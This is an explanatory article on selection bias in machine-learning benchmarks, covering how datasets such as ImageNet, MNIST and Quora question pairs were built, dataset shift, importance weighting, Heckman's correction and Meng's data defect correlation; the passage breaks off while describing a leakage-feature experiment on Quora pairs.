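# Selection bias in benchmark datasets and its effect on generalisation and reported scores

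## What a benchmark score claims and how selection distorts it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring answers to them. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure and compare machine-learning models. If a model answers 90% of a benchmark's customer questions correctly, that figure measures its accuracy on those questions only. A company choosing a model wants to know how it will handle everything customers ask next month. That full set of cases, which the score should describe, is called the target population. The 90% applies to the target population only if the test questions resemble it.

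Often they do not, because of how the test questions got there. Someone decided where to collect them, threw some out and kept the rest. Selection bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and its target population that arises from such choices. (Some papers on language models use the same phrase for a model's preference for certain answer positions in multiple-choice questions, which is a different matter.)

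### How a benchmark is built

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, which defines what the model must predict; a dataset with separate training and evaluation parts; a metric; and a public leaderboard. Selection occurs when people build the dataset. They find a source, filter its items, attach a correct answer (a label) to each, and divide the result into training, validation and test parts (a split). Developers fit a model on the training part, compare candidate versions on the validation part, and measure the chosen version on the test part.

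ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision after 2010, went through all of these steps. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes how ImageNet's makers took nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and searched for them on search engines and the photo site Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, then judged whether each image matched its noun. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that at least ten workers judged each image, and that the makers removed duplicates and images on which the workers disagreed. The version that became the standard benchmark has 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog and three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

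A photograph's inclusion in ImageNet depended on whether a search engine returned it for an English noun, whether strangers agreed about it, and whether its category was on the list. The chance that a given case from the target population enters the dataset is its selection probability. This was low for a blurry picture of an unusual object and much higher for a clear picture of a terrier. The agreement filter was meant to keep wrong labels out, but it also made the images less varied than the photographs people take.

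Recent benchmarks have the same problem, and their makers sometimes admit it. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well language models represent the past, draws on 187 published sources from one century and in one language. Its limitations section acknowledges that published writing leans towards elite experience, and that testing how ordinary people thought in 1850 would require other material, which would be very hard to assemble. That skew comes from the source material. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, filtering can introduce skew, because the makers kept grammar items that some of a panel of five language models had got wrong.

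*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) formally defines evaluation as three functions: one selects the items, one scores the model on each item, and one aggregates the item scores into a single number. Two teams can test the same model with the same scoring rule and honestly report different results because they selected different items.

### What a reader infers from the score

For a model f and n test items, a benchmark reports the empirical error (or accuracy, which is its complement):

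R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, for example 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The reader wants to know the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over new cases from the same distribution. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the empirical error is a fair estimate of R(f). The test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

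These conditions do not specify which distribution that is. If the makers of a dataset removed every ambiguous item, the remaining items are draws from a distribution of unambiguous cases. All three conditions can then hold, and R(f) is a good estimate of the error on unambiguous cases. A reader who takes it for the error on all cases has added an assumption, usually without noticing. *Datasets* denies that a sentence such as "the state of the art accuracy for image classification is 95%" can be true or false as it stands, because the number depends too heavily on which images someone collected.

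*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names two of the possible readings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The distinction helps, but "similar" still means similar to the questions the benchmark's makers chose. A benchmark of short, tidy questions supports a claim about such questions in general, but it doesn't show whether customers ask them.

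Readers often also infer from a benchmark score that a model will be useful in some application. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of WeatherBench, a weather forecasting benchmark whose standard metrics often penalise errors on rare, damaging events such as storms too lightly. The top model on its leaderboard may therefore not be the best choice for issuing storm warnings. This problem would remain even if the weather data were perfectly representative.

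### Selection bias and dataset shift

A team building a dataset has to choose its target population. For a loan-approval system, the online textbook publisher Runestone Academy suggests people who live in the state where the system will operate, have applied for loans before, own credit cards, and so on. Public records will cover one part of that group and a survey another. Many teams never make this choice because they use a dataset that somebody else compiled, which gives them a convenience sample, one taken because it was easy to obtain.

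*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training data and in the data a model meets in deployment. A test set can differ from deployment data in the same way. The paper treats selection bias as one cause of shift and changes in the world as another. For example, a spam filter can become outdated even though nobody made a mistake in collecting its data. Three kinds of shift come up repeatedly, and the examples of them below are from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

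| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each sort of input occurs | The relation of input to label | A classifier learns cats and dogs from photographs and then meets cartoons |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs | What inputs with a given label look like | A disease becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same |
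| Concept shift | The relation of input to label | How often each sort of input occurs | The usual word for a soft drink differs between parts of the United States |

Selection can produce any of these shifts. Discarding long queries creates covariate shift. Balancing a dataset so that a rare disease makes up half the cases creates label shift, and dataset makers often do this on purpose to give the model enough examples to learn from. If inclusion depends on the input and the label together, the relation between the two changes as well.

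Definitions of "selection bias" vary. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), uses the term only for selection that depends on the label, and classes selection on the input alone as covariate shift. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use it whenever the sampled distribution differs from the true one. The broader definition suits benchmarks better because either kind of selection can change a score.

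### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually guard against inflated scores by testing a model on items it has never seen. This works well against ordinary overfitting, in which the model memorises incidental features of its training items. The test items lack those features, so the model scores lower on them and the developer notices.

A test set drawn at random from a skewed dataset will usually have the same skew, so the test score won't reveal it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease mainly of older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students as the healthy group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by differences in age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption. If the startup had shuffled its samples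 and set aside a fifth for testing, the healthy samples in that fifth would also have come from students. The classifier would have scored close to 100% on people it had never seen, but the score would not have shown whether it could tell sick older men from healthy ones.

Let s = 1 mark a case that entered the dataset. A random split makes the training, validation and test parts all samples from the same distribution, P(x, y | s = 1). The test score therefore estimates E[ℓ | s = 1], the average loss among selected cases, but the reader wants E[ℓ], the average loss over the whole target population. Neither the split nor a larger test set collected in the same way affects the gap between these two quantities. Formal models of selection describe the conditions under which other information can close it.

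MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, was made by reshuffling data from NIST. According to *Datasets*, the original training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups' digits and split them again into training and test sets. This made the test a cleaner measure of performance on the mixture, but test scores no longer showed how well a model trained on one group's handwriting reads the other's.

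The blood classifier would have learned a pattern that holds in the dataset and fails outside it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, study an especially clear form of this, the leakage feature, which is a property that comes from how the dataset was assembled and predicts the label despite having nothing to do with an item's content. In Quora's public set of question pairs, for instance, the number of times a question occurs helps to predict whether a pair is labelled a duplicate. A model can pick up such a pattern without anyone intending it. Validation then makes the problem worse, because a developer who keeps the version that scores best on the validation part will tend to keep the one that exploits the pattern most. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*,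 counts models that exploit artifacts of the data among the reasons test scores give a skewed picture of what models can do.

### A worse model and a misleading score

Skewed data can make a model worse, make its score misleading, or both, and the two problems need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag call the first representation bias and the second evaluation bias. Representation bias arises when the development data contain too few examples of some part of the population the model will be used on, so the model does badly there. Evaluation bias arises when the test data or an outside benchmark do not reflect that population, so the score is misleading however good the model is. In ImageNet, an example of representation bias, about 45% of the images came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it recognised categories such as "bridegroom"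 less well in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. These errors would barely lower the score on a test set with the same geographic mix.

Either harm can occur alone. A team with skewed training data and a representative test set has a poor model but an accurate score. This is the better position, because the team will learn from the score that the model is poor. Representation bias can also occur without selection bias. Suresh and Guttag point out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample contains few of its members, and the model may serve them badly.

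A score can also mislead when the model needs no repair. Storkey argues that covariate shift gives no reason to change a model that has captured the true relation between input and label. If a model correctly predicts lung cancer from a person's smoking habits, a smoking ban that changes how many people smoke does not make its prediction for any one person wrong. But its average accuracy can still change, because the average depends on how many cases of each kind it includes.

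Two invented models answer search queries. Model A is right on 95% of short queries and 60% of long ones, while Model B is right on 88% of short queries and 80% of long ones. The makers of a benchmark remove queries on which their annotators disagree. Most of these are long, so 90% of the queries left in the benchmark are short. In use, only 40% of queries are short.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
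| Short queries | 95% | 88% |
| Long queries | 60% | 80% |
| Benchmark: 90% short, 10% long | 91.5% | 87.2% |
| Use: 40% short, 60% long | 74.0% | 83.2% |

Each overall score is a weighted average. For Model A on the benchmark it is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, and in use it is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74. A leads by 4.3 points on the benchmark and trails by 9.2 in use, even though neither model has changed and every label is correct. The models tie when short queries make up 20/27 of the total, or about 74%, and A leads only above that share. A buyer who knows the mix of queries in their own service can use the top two rows to work out which model would score higher there, but can't do so from the overall scores alone.

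Even the 60% and 80% in the top two rows are probably too high if the annotators' filter let through only the clearest long queries, and no reweighting of short against long queries will correct them.

A reversal of this sort also requires models with different strengths. If one model is better at nearly everything, changing the mix of items changes the scores but not the ranking. This is roughly what happened with ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from a range of studies that accuracies fell sharply on other image datasets, but the ranking of models largely held.

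### Other reasons a score can be wrong

Random sampling error comes from chance in which questions are drawn, and it shrinks as the test set grows. With 10,000 queries in the invented benchmark, the 95% margin around Model A's 91.5% would be about half a point either way, but its accuracy in use would still be 74%. The wider margins around generalized accuracy are worth reporting because they can change how models compare. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found pairs of language models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. These margins allow for the chance that another draw of similar questions would have given different results, but not for bias in how the questions were selected.

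Label error means that the recorded answer is wrong, or is only one of several defensible ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) tests statistical tools for finding faulty items on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Correcting a label does not change which items are in the set, and deleting doubtful items can introduce further skew. Storkey gives the example of a handwriting collector who discards illegible characters, when some characters are more likely than others to be illegible.

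Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or their answers, so the model can recall what it should work out. The standard defence is to keep test sets secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets. Adaptive overfitting occurs when developers repeatedly choose models by their results on the same test set. This can inflate scores even if no model ever trains on a test item, although *Datasets* finds surprisingly little sign of it on ImageNet. Fresh items, collected by the old procedure and kept secret, would deal with both problems but not with selection bias, which comes from the procedure itself.

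Selective reporting involves choosing results rather than items. A developer who runs a model on twelve benchmarks and publishes only the best four scores makes the model look better than it is, even if all twelve benchmarks are representative. Storkey also counts this as a form of selection, because striking positive results are more likely to be published than dull negative ones. However, publishing all twelve results fixes the problem without changing any dataset.

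## The statistics of selection: what can and cannot be corrected

Economists worked on selection bias long before machine-learning researchers did, because so much of their data comes from people who choose whether to appear in it. Suppose an economist wants to know how much schooling raises the wages people can earn, but has wages only for people with jobs. Someone with little schooling and only poor offers may stay out of work, so their wage is missing from the data. The people with little schooling who do work tend to have had unusually good offers, so schooling appears to raise wages less than it does.

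Heckman (1977), in *Sample Bias As A Specification Error*, a working paper that appeared in the journal *Econometrica* in 1979, treated this as a problem of a missing variable. Let the wage be y = βx + u, where x is schooling and u is everything else that affects pay. The wage enters the data only if another quantity, γz + v, is above zero, where z holds the known influences on whether a person works and v the unknown ones. If u and v are correlated, the average wage among people in the data is

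E[y | x, z, selected] = βx + c·λ(γz)

Here λ is a known function, the inverse Mills ratio, which is largest for people who were unlikely to be selected, and c depends on the correlation between u and v. A regression of wages on schooling alone leaves out the second term, so the estimate of β absorbs part of it. Heckman's remedy is to first estimate γ from data on who is in the sample and who is not, then compute λ for each selected person and add it to the regression as an extra variable.

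Heckman's method needs z for the people who are missing, and it assumes linear equations with normally distributed noise. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method doesn't carry over to classifiers because the missing term takes a different form in non-linear models, so adding the inverse Mills ratio no longer corrects the bias. Heckman's more general idea, estimating how likely each case was to be selected and using that estimate to correct the results, did carry over.

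### Four ways into a dataset

*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) defines the problem for classification. Each case in the target population has an input x, a label y and a selection variable s, which is 1 if the case enters the dataset and 0 if it does not. The analyst's options for dealing with the bias depend on how s is related to x and y. The examples in this table come from an invented search benchmark.

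| Selection depends on | Example | What a correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | The makers draw queries from the log by lottery | Nothing, because there is no bias |
| The input only | The makers drop long queries more often than short ones | The selection probability of each kind of input |
| The label only | The makers keep all queries with no good answer and a tenth of the rest | The true frequency of each label |
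| Input and label together | Annotators keep a long query only if its right answer is the one they expected | Information or assumptions from outside the selected data |

Selection on the label alone is the label shift described in the previous section, and it is easy to correct if the true label frequencies are known. If 1% of patients have a disease but half the cases in a dataset do, each sick patient should get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each healthy one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the true frequencies are unknown, an analyst can often estimate them from unlabelled cases. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a method that does this using a classifier's known error rates. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. If it flags 5.85% of the patients at a new hospital, then 1% of the hospital's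 patients are sick, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.85%.

Zadrozny considers selection on the input alone the most important case in practice. In this case, selection does not depend on the label y once the input x is known, so P(s=1 | x, y) = P(s=1 | x). This condition is demanding because x must include everything that influenced selection, even things unrelated to the label. In a study of a drug's side effects, for example, x must contain whatever doctors looked at when they decided whom to treat. Zadrozny concedes that the condition will often fail, but defends it as more realistic than the usual assumption of no bias.

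### Weights that undo selection on the input

When the condition holds, there is an exact correction. Let h be the model, ℓ its loss on a case, and give each selected case the weight

w(x) = P(s=1) / P(s=1 | x)

This is an importance weight: it exceeds 1 for inputs that the makers under-sampled and falls below 1 for inputs that they over-sampled. Zadrozny's bias correction theorem states that if P(s=1 | x) is above zero for every x, the weighted average loss on selected cases equals the average loss on the whole target population:

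E[w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) | s=1] = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

The proof takes a few lines. Written out, the left-hand side is a sum over all inputs and labels:

Σ w(x) ℓ(h(x), y) P(x, y | s=1)

By Bayes' rule, P(x, y | s=1) = P(s=1 | x, y) P(x, y) / P(s=1). The condition on selection allows P(s=1 | x) to replace P(s=1 | x, y). Multiplying by w(x) then cancels both selection terms and leaves P(x, y), so the sum becomes

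Σ ℓ(h(x), y) P(x, y) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)]

The label plays no part in the weight, which is why the proof needs selection to ignore it.

For the two search models in the previous section, short queries made up 90% of the benchmark but 40% of use, so each short query gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and each long one 0.6/0.1 = 6. Model A's weighted score is 0.9 × 0.44 × 95 + 0.1 × 6 × 60 = 74%, which equals its accuracy in use. The same weights give Model B 83.2%, so the weighted scores rank the two models correctly.

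Zadrozny tested the correction on real records of donations to a charity. She kept each donor from the lower half of the income scale with probability 0.3 and each from the upper half with probability 0.9. Richer donors gave more, so the plain average of the selected donations was consistently too high. Across 1,000 repetitions, the weighted averages centred on 15.62, the mean of the full set, though they varied slightly more than the unweighted ones. The experiment supports little beyond the arithmetic, because Zadrozny had set the selection probabilities herself and therefore knew them.

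Outside such experiments, an analyst has to estimate the selection probabilities. Zadrozny suggests training a second classifier to predict s from x, which requires a sample of the whole population but none of its labels. A company with a complete query log could do this by marking which queries went into its benchmark. Researchers have also used importance weights to neutralise a leakage feature in Quora's question pairs.

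### Models that survive selection, and scores that do not

Selection on the input doesn't change P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, so a learning method that captures this relation should be unharmed. Zadrozny called a method local if, with enough data, its output depends only on P(y | x), and global if it also depends on how often each input occurs. She classified logistic regression as local. The global methods included naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent once the label is known), decision trees and soft-margin support vector machines (which draw a boundary between classes while tolerating some errors).

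She tested the classification on Adult, a public dataset of census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the biased training samples, people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as people over 30. She drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples at each of several sample sizes, trained each method on them, and measured its error on the full test set, which had no added bias.

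As the samples grew, the gap between biased and unbiased training shrank for logistic regression but stayed the same for the support vector machine. Naive Bayes did worst, and its error rate rose as the amount of biased training data increased. Decision trees performed very well, contrary to the prediction. Zadrozny tentatively suggested that the bias distorts the tests a tree uses to split the data, but not the class estimates at the ends of its branches.

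A year later Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, revised the scheme in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They argued that whether a method is local or global depends on whether it can represent the true relation of input to label. For example, a straight line fitted to points on a curve cannot match the curve everywhere. It fits best where the points are densest, so moving the points along the curve changes the line. If the true relation is straight, the line comes out the same wherever the points lie.

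Fan and colleagues built artificial datasets on which selection did not harm naive Bayes or decision trees. They also trained classifiers to tell apart posts from different internet newsgroups, comparing a random split with a split by date. The split by date was skewed because topics fade. "Waco", for example, was common in the earlier posts about guns and absent from the later ones. On the Middle East and guns pair, the decision tree's error rate rose from 10.5% with the random split to 20.3% with the split by date. Their evidence that selection harms logistic regression is much weaker. They report harm on three of the six pairs, but the error rate never changed by more than half a percentage point, and it fell on two of those three pairs.

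So a flexible model with plenty of data may be nearly as good as one trained on a fair sample, at least on inputs the dataset's makers didn't select too rarely. But selection can still bias the model's score, because the score depends on the mix of inputs. Zadrozny therefore holds that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training.

Much of the later theory concerns training only. In *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) note that only the training sample needs correcting, which is true in their setting because their test points come from the true distribution. Benchmark users seldom have such test points, so their validation data need correcting too. Kimura and Hino describe a form of cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data to test on) that applies importance weights to the validation errors. Weighting the comparison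 between the two search models changes the better-scoring model from A to B.

### Where weighting breaks down

The theorem excludes inputs with a selection probability of zero. If the makers of the search benchmark had removed every Spanish query, calculating the weight for Spanish queries would require dividing by zero, and there would be no Spanish results to apply it to. An analyst could then only narrow the claim to queries in other languages. Hard cut-offs like this are common in dataset building because a rule such as "remove anything over 50 words" is easy to write and run.

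Small selection probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. In the search example, each long query has a weight of 6, so a tenth of the items determine 60% of the score, and chance errors on those items are multiplied by six. A standard approximation for the loss of precision divides the number of items by the average squared weight, with the weights scaled to average 1. Here the average squared weight is 0.9 × 0.44² + 0.1 × 6² ≈ 3.8, so 10,000 weighted queries are about as informative as 2,650 random ones. That loss may be acceptable, but it often would not be if selection probabilities varied by a factor of 1,000. *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* cites large estimation errors under strong selection as its reason for abandoning plain reweighting.

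One response, described by Kimura and Hino, is to flatten the weights by raising each to a power between 0 and 1. This makes the results more stable but introduces some bias. With a power of one half, the weights in the search example become 0.67 and 2.45, and the 10,000 queries give about as much precision as 7,100 random ones. But Model A's score is then 84.9%, nearly 11 points above its accuracy in use. Model B scores 85.7%, so the ranking is still right, but by less than a point.

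Errors in the estimated probabilities are harder to notice. If the true selection probability of an input is 0.02 and the estimate is 0.01, its weight is twice as large as it should be. The same error of 0.01 on a probability of 0.5 changes the weight by about 2%. The estimates therefore need to be most accurate for rarely selected inputs, which have the least data.

Cortes and colleagues worked out how much such errors can matter. They assume that the analyst groups similar inputs and estimates each group's selection probability as the share of its members that entered the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total distance between the estimated and the correct weights is then at most

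B² √[(log 2m′ + log(1/δ)) / (p₀n)]

where n is the size of the unlabelled pool, m′ the number of distinct inputs in the sample, and p₀ the frequency of the rarest input. B is the largest inverse selection probability, true or estimated. Its square dominates the formula: if the least likely input to enter has a probability of 1/10, B² is at least 100, and at 1/100 it is at least 10,000. A larger unlabelled pool helps, but only through the square root, and mainly by supplying more examples of the rarest input.

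Cortes and colleagues biased the training data for nine numerical prediction tasks and compared ways of weighting the data to correct the bias. Weights based on the true selection probabilities reduced error on all nine tasks, including from 0.509 to 0.390 on one housing dataset. Probabilities estimated by grouping similar cases also reduced error on all nine, usually by less. Kernel mean matching, a popular technique that computes weights directly without estimating probabilities, gave higher error than no weighting on four of the nine. The test favoured weighting, because for each task the experimenters tried ten random biases and kept the one for which correct weights helped most. Practitioners cannot choose the bias in their data, and poorly estimated weights can produce more error than no weighting.

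### When selection depends on the label too

Suppose a company's log contains 1,000 long queries. Its benchmark keeps 400 of them, and a model answers 320 of those correctly, or 80%. Weighting the 400 to represent all 1,000 assumes that the model is right on 80% of the other 600. If the annotators dropped queries because their answers were unexpected, that assumption may be badly wrong. The results on the 400 are consistent with any overall accuracy from 32%, if the model failed on all 600 of the others, to 92%, if it succeeded on all of them.

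In symbols,

P(x, y) = P(x, y | s=1) × P(s=1) / P(s=1 | x, y)

The selected data determine the first factor on the right. They can't be used to estimate P(s=1 | x, y), because that would require labels for cases that were never selected. Different target populations, each paired with a suitable selection rule, can therefore produce the same dataset, and an analyst can't distinguish them by collecting more data selected in the same way. Having the 600 missing queries without their answers doesn't solve the problem either, because the analyst can count them but can't mark the model's responses.

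Zadrozny allows one exception, which is that weighting works if some further recorded variable fully controls selection and the analyst has it for the rejected cases as well as the selected ones. For example, a team that rated every query for clarity, and then kept clear queries more often than unclear ones, could weight by the rating. This would not work if the team had deleted every query below a certain rating, because those queries would have had a selection probability of zero.

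Mai and colleagues propose a method, BiasCorr, for training classifiers in this situation. In their example, a university knows the school grades and test scores of all its first-year students, but records later achievement only for those who have declared a major. BiasCorr uses one classifier to predict the missing labels and another to estimate how likely each student was to have a recorded label, then fits a joint model of selection and achievement. The model needs some variables that help explain selection but are not used to predict achievement, and it assumes that the noise in the two equations is jointly normal. Mai and colleagues prove that, depending on how many labels are missing, their estimate of the loss is less biased than that of an older method. This result is useful, but the method still relies on assumptions about the unlabelled students that the labelled ones cannot confirm.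 It also relies on predicted labels from a classifier trained only on the labelled students.

It is usually better to label a sample of the excluded data. If the company labels 100 of its 600 discarded queries, picked at random, it will know the model's accuracy on the discarded part to within about 10 points, and on all long queries to within about 6. Without those labels, accuracy on all long queries could lie anywhere in a 60-point range. Sampling estimators for evaluation build on the same idea.

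### An exact formula for the error

All the corrections so far depend on assumptions about how selection works. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived a formula for the error of a sample average that holds under any form of selection. The formula shows how much selection is enough to make a score unreliable, but it doesn't correct the error.

Let the target population contain N cases, of which n are in the benchmark, and let f = n/N be the sampled fraction. For each case let g be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and let s be the selection variable as before. Picking a case uniformly at random from the whole population gives E[g], the true accuracy, and E[s], which is f. The benchmark score is the number of selected cases answered correctly divided by the number selected, or E[sg]/E[s]. Its error is therefore

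E[sg]/E[s] − E[g] = (E[sg] − E[s]E[g]) / E[s] = Cov(s, g) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because s takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Writing ρ for the correlation between s and g, and σ for the standard deviation of g, gives

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the population, between being in the sample and the quantity being measured. The formula is an exact algebraic identity, but it assumes that the recorded values are correct, so it does not account for wrong labels.

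If a benchmark has 10,000 queries taken from a log of 10 million, the sampled fraction f is 0.001 and √((1−f)/f) ≈ 31.6. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, the standard deviation σ is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. With a data defect correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.063. Measured accuracy is therefore 86.3%, or 6.3 points too high, while the usual 95% margin of error for 10,000 items is only about 0.8 points.

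Meng also expresses the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the number of randomly drawn items that would have the same typical error. This is approximately f / ((1−f)ρ²), which is 40 here, so the 10,000 queries the company paid to label give an estimate about as accurate as one from 40 queries drawn at random.

When f is tiny, ρ must be small too, which is partly why people often find Meng's results hard to believe. In this example ρ can't exceed 0.016, the value it would reach if the model got every selected query right, so a correlation of 0.005 is not negligible. A more natural measure compares how likely the model's successes and failures are to enter the benchmark. The benchmark contains 8,632 of the log's 8 million successes and 1,368 of its 2 million failures, so a success is about 1.6 times as likely to enter as a failure. The same calculation for other ratios gives the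 following.

| Selection probability of successes relative to failures | Score (true accuracy 80%) | Data defect correlation | Equivalent random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | −0.0105 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 81.5% | 0.0012 | about 730 |
| 1.6 | 86.3% | 0.0050 | 40 |
| 2 | 88.9% | 0.0070 | 20 |

Annotators who discard confusing queries could easily produce a ratio of 1.6 without knowing anything about the model. Even a ratio of 1.1, which few people would notice by reading the items, makes 10,000 queries only as informative as about 730 randomly sampled ones.

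Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct the bias. Meng sums this up as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If the company collects 100,000 queries and the ratio stays at 1.6, the score is still 86.3%, but the nominal margin of error shrinks to about a quarter of a point.

He also proposes a "law of large populations". The error relative to the standard error of a random sample of the same size is √(N−1) × ρ, so it grows with the size of the population. This assumes that ρ stays fixed, which is doubtful for benchmarks. If the company's log grew tenfold while the benchmark stayed at 10,000 queries and the ratio at 1.6, ρ would fall and the score would still be 6.3 points too high. The ratio is therefore probably safer to reason about than ρ.

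Meng extended the formula to weighted averages. Weights can lower the correlation, but uneven weights also increase the factor that multiplies it. The weights of 0.44 and 6 in the search example nearly double that factor, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by roughly half or more. Good weights cut it by far more than half, but Meng sees little prospect that estimated weights could lower it to the level of random sampling, which is typically around 0.0003 for 10 million cases.

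### The 2016 election and the unknown correlation

The data defect correlation can't be computed from the sample, because every case in the sample has s = 1. Anyone who could compute it would also know the error and could subtract it. Computing it requires the true average from another source, such as an election result.

Meng compared the official results of the 2016 US presidential election with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. He used the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, and calculated the correlation between voting for a candidate and reporting that vote in the survey for each state and Washington DC. The correlations for Hillary Clinton centred on zero. Those for Donald Trump were almost all negative and averaged about −0.005, which means that his voters were slightly less likely to take part and say they had voted for him.

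Meng then imagined pooling all the polls from the final weeks, which he roughly guessed might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With a correlation of −0.005, their combined answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400, with a margin of error of around 5 points instead of the 0.06 expected from a random sample of 2.3 million. In the survey itself, the conventional 95% interval for Trump's share contained the true result only in Washington DC, Hawaii and Vermont, and the misses tended to be worse in states with more voters. He deliberately left out the weighting that pollsters normally apply, so these figures describe raw responses, not published forecasts.

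The value of −0.005 reflects how willing one candidate's supporters were to answer a survey, and there is no reason to expect the same number for a set of search queries or photographs. Each model tested on a benchmark also has its own data defect correlation, because g records whether that particular model succeeds.

The same formula applies to the difference between two models' scores, with g replaced by the difference between their results on each case. If selection favours easy items and both models benefit equally, the errors in their scores cancel, and the gap between them is accurate even though both scores are too high. This would explain why the ranking of ImageNet models largely held on other image datasets. In the search example the errors did not cancel, because the benchmark overstated Model A's accuracy by 17.5 points and Model B's by 4.

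Theory therefore does not determine how large the correlation is for real benchmarks, or whether it differs much between the models people compare. Measuring either requires an independent measure of accuracy on the target population, such as a labelled random sample of the requests a system receives.

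## Quora question pairs: predicting the label without reading the questions

Quora is a website where people post questions for other users to answer. Users often post the same question in different words, which scatters the answers over several pages, so Quora wants software that detects duplicates. In 2017 it released about 400,000 pairs of questions, each labelled duplicate or not, and researchers have trained and compared language models on them ever since. Part of the dataset's selection bias can be detected without any outside sample, because a classifier given only which questions Quora paired with which, without their text, predicts the labels almost as well as a neural network given the text.

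### How Quora chose the pairs

*Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2020) explains that two questions count as duplicates if they have the same intent, so that one answer would serve both. Two questions picked at random from the site almost never meet that standard, so Quora could not build a useful dataset by pairing questions at random. According to Quora's release notes, reproduced on the data site Baselight, its first sampling method returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates. Quora therefore added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions" on similar topics. It also removed some questions, such as those with extremely long details, and warned users not to treat the rest as representative of what people ask on Quora. About 37% of the released pairs are duplicates.

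The labels also have problems. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023) found no detailed account of how Quora produced the labels, and cites a blind check in which an independent reviewer agreed with Quora's label on 83.5% of 200 pairs.

### The pairs as a graph

Zhang and colleagues studied three leakage features: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second occurs, and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. If each question is drawn as a point and each pair as a line between two points, a question's frequency is the number of lines that meet at its point, and the third feature is the number of neighbours that the two points share.

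Suppose a small dataset pairs question 1 with questions 2, 3 and 5, and also pairs question 2 with questions 3, 4 and 6. For questions 1 and 2, the features are 3, 4 and 1, because question 1 has three partners, question 2 has four, and they share question 3. For questions 2 and 6, the features are 4, 1 and 0. In Quora's data, two questions that both occur often are usually duplicates, while a frequent question and a rare one usually aren't. So questions 1 and 2 would be more likely to be duplicates than questions 2 and 6.

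Zhang and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from the added non-duplicates. If Quora built these pairs from fresh "related questions", many of those questions would occur only once or twice. This explanation fits the pattern, but it remains a guess because the researchers had no record of Quora's sampling.

To measure how well the three numerical features predict the label without any text, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on only those features from about 384,000 pairs. They then tested it on 10,000 pairs, half of which were duplicates.

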